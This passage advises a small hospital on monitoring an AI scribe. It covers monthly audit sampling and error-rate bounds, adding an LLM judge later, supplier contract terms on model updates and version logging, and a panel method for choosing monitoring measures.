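At four minutes per report, the audit would take four hours a month. If it found no errors in five months, the upper limit on the average error rate over that period would be about 1%. A new fault in the fifth month could still go undetected, so the tests matter even in a small programme.

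The hospital can add an LLM judge later, since staff need time to read its flags and the hospital would first need enough confirmed errors to set a suitable cut-off. The contract with the supplier is more urgent and should require advance notice of model updates, a log of which version produced each entry, and a way to return to the previous version. Without these, a hospital that finds an error may be unable to trace the other records the error affected.

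The hospital can add other measures later. UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring* describes how a panel chose measures for monitoring UCSF's AI scribe. The panel scored each proposal, which went forward only if it scored at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility. A small hospital could do the same in one meeting and drop any measure that nobody has time to review.
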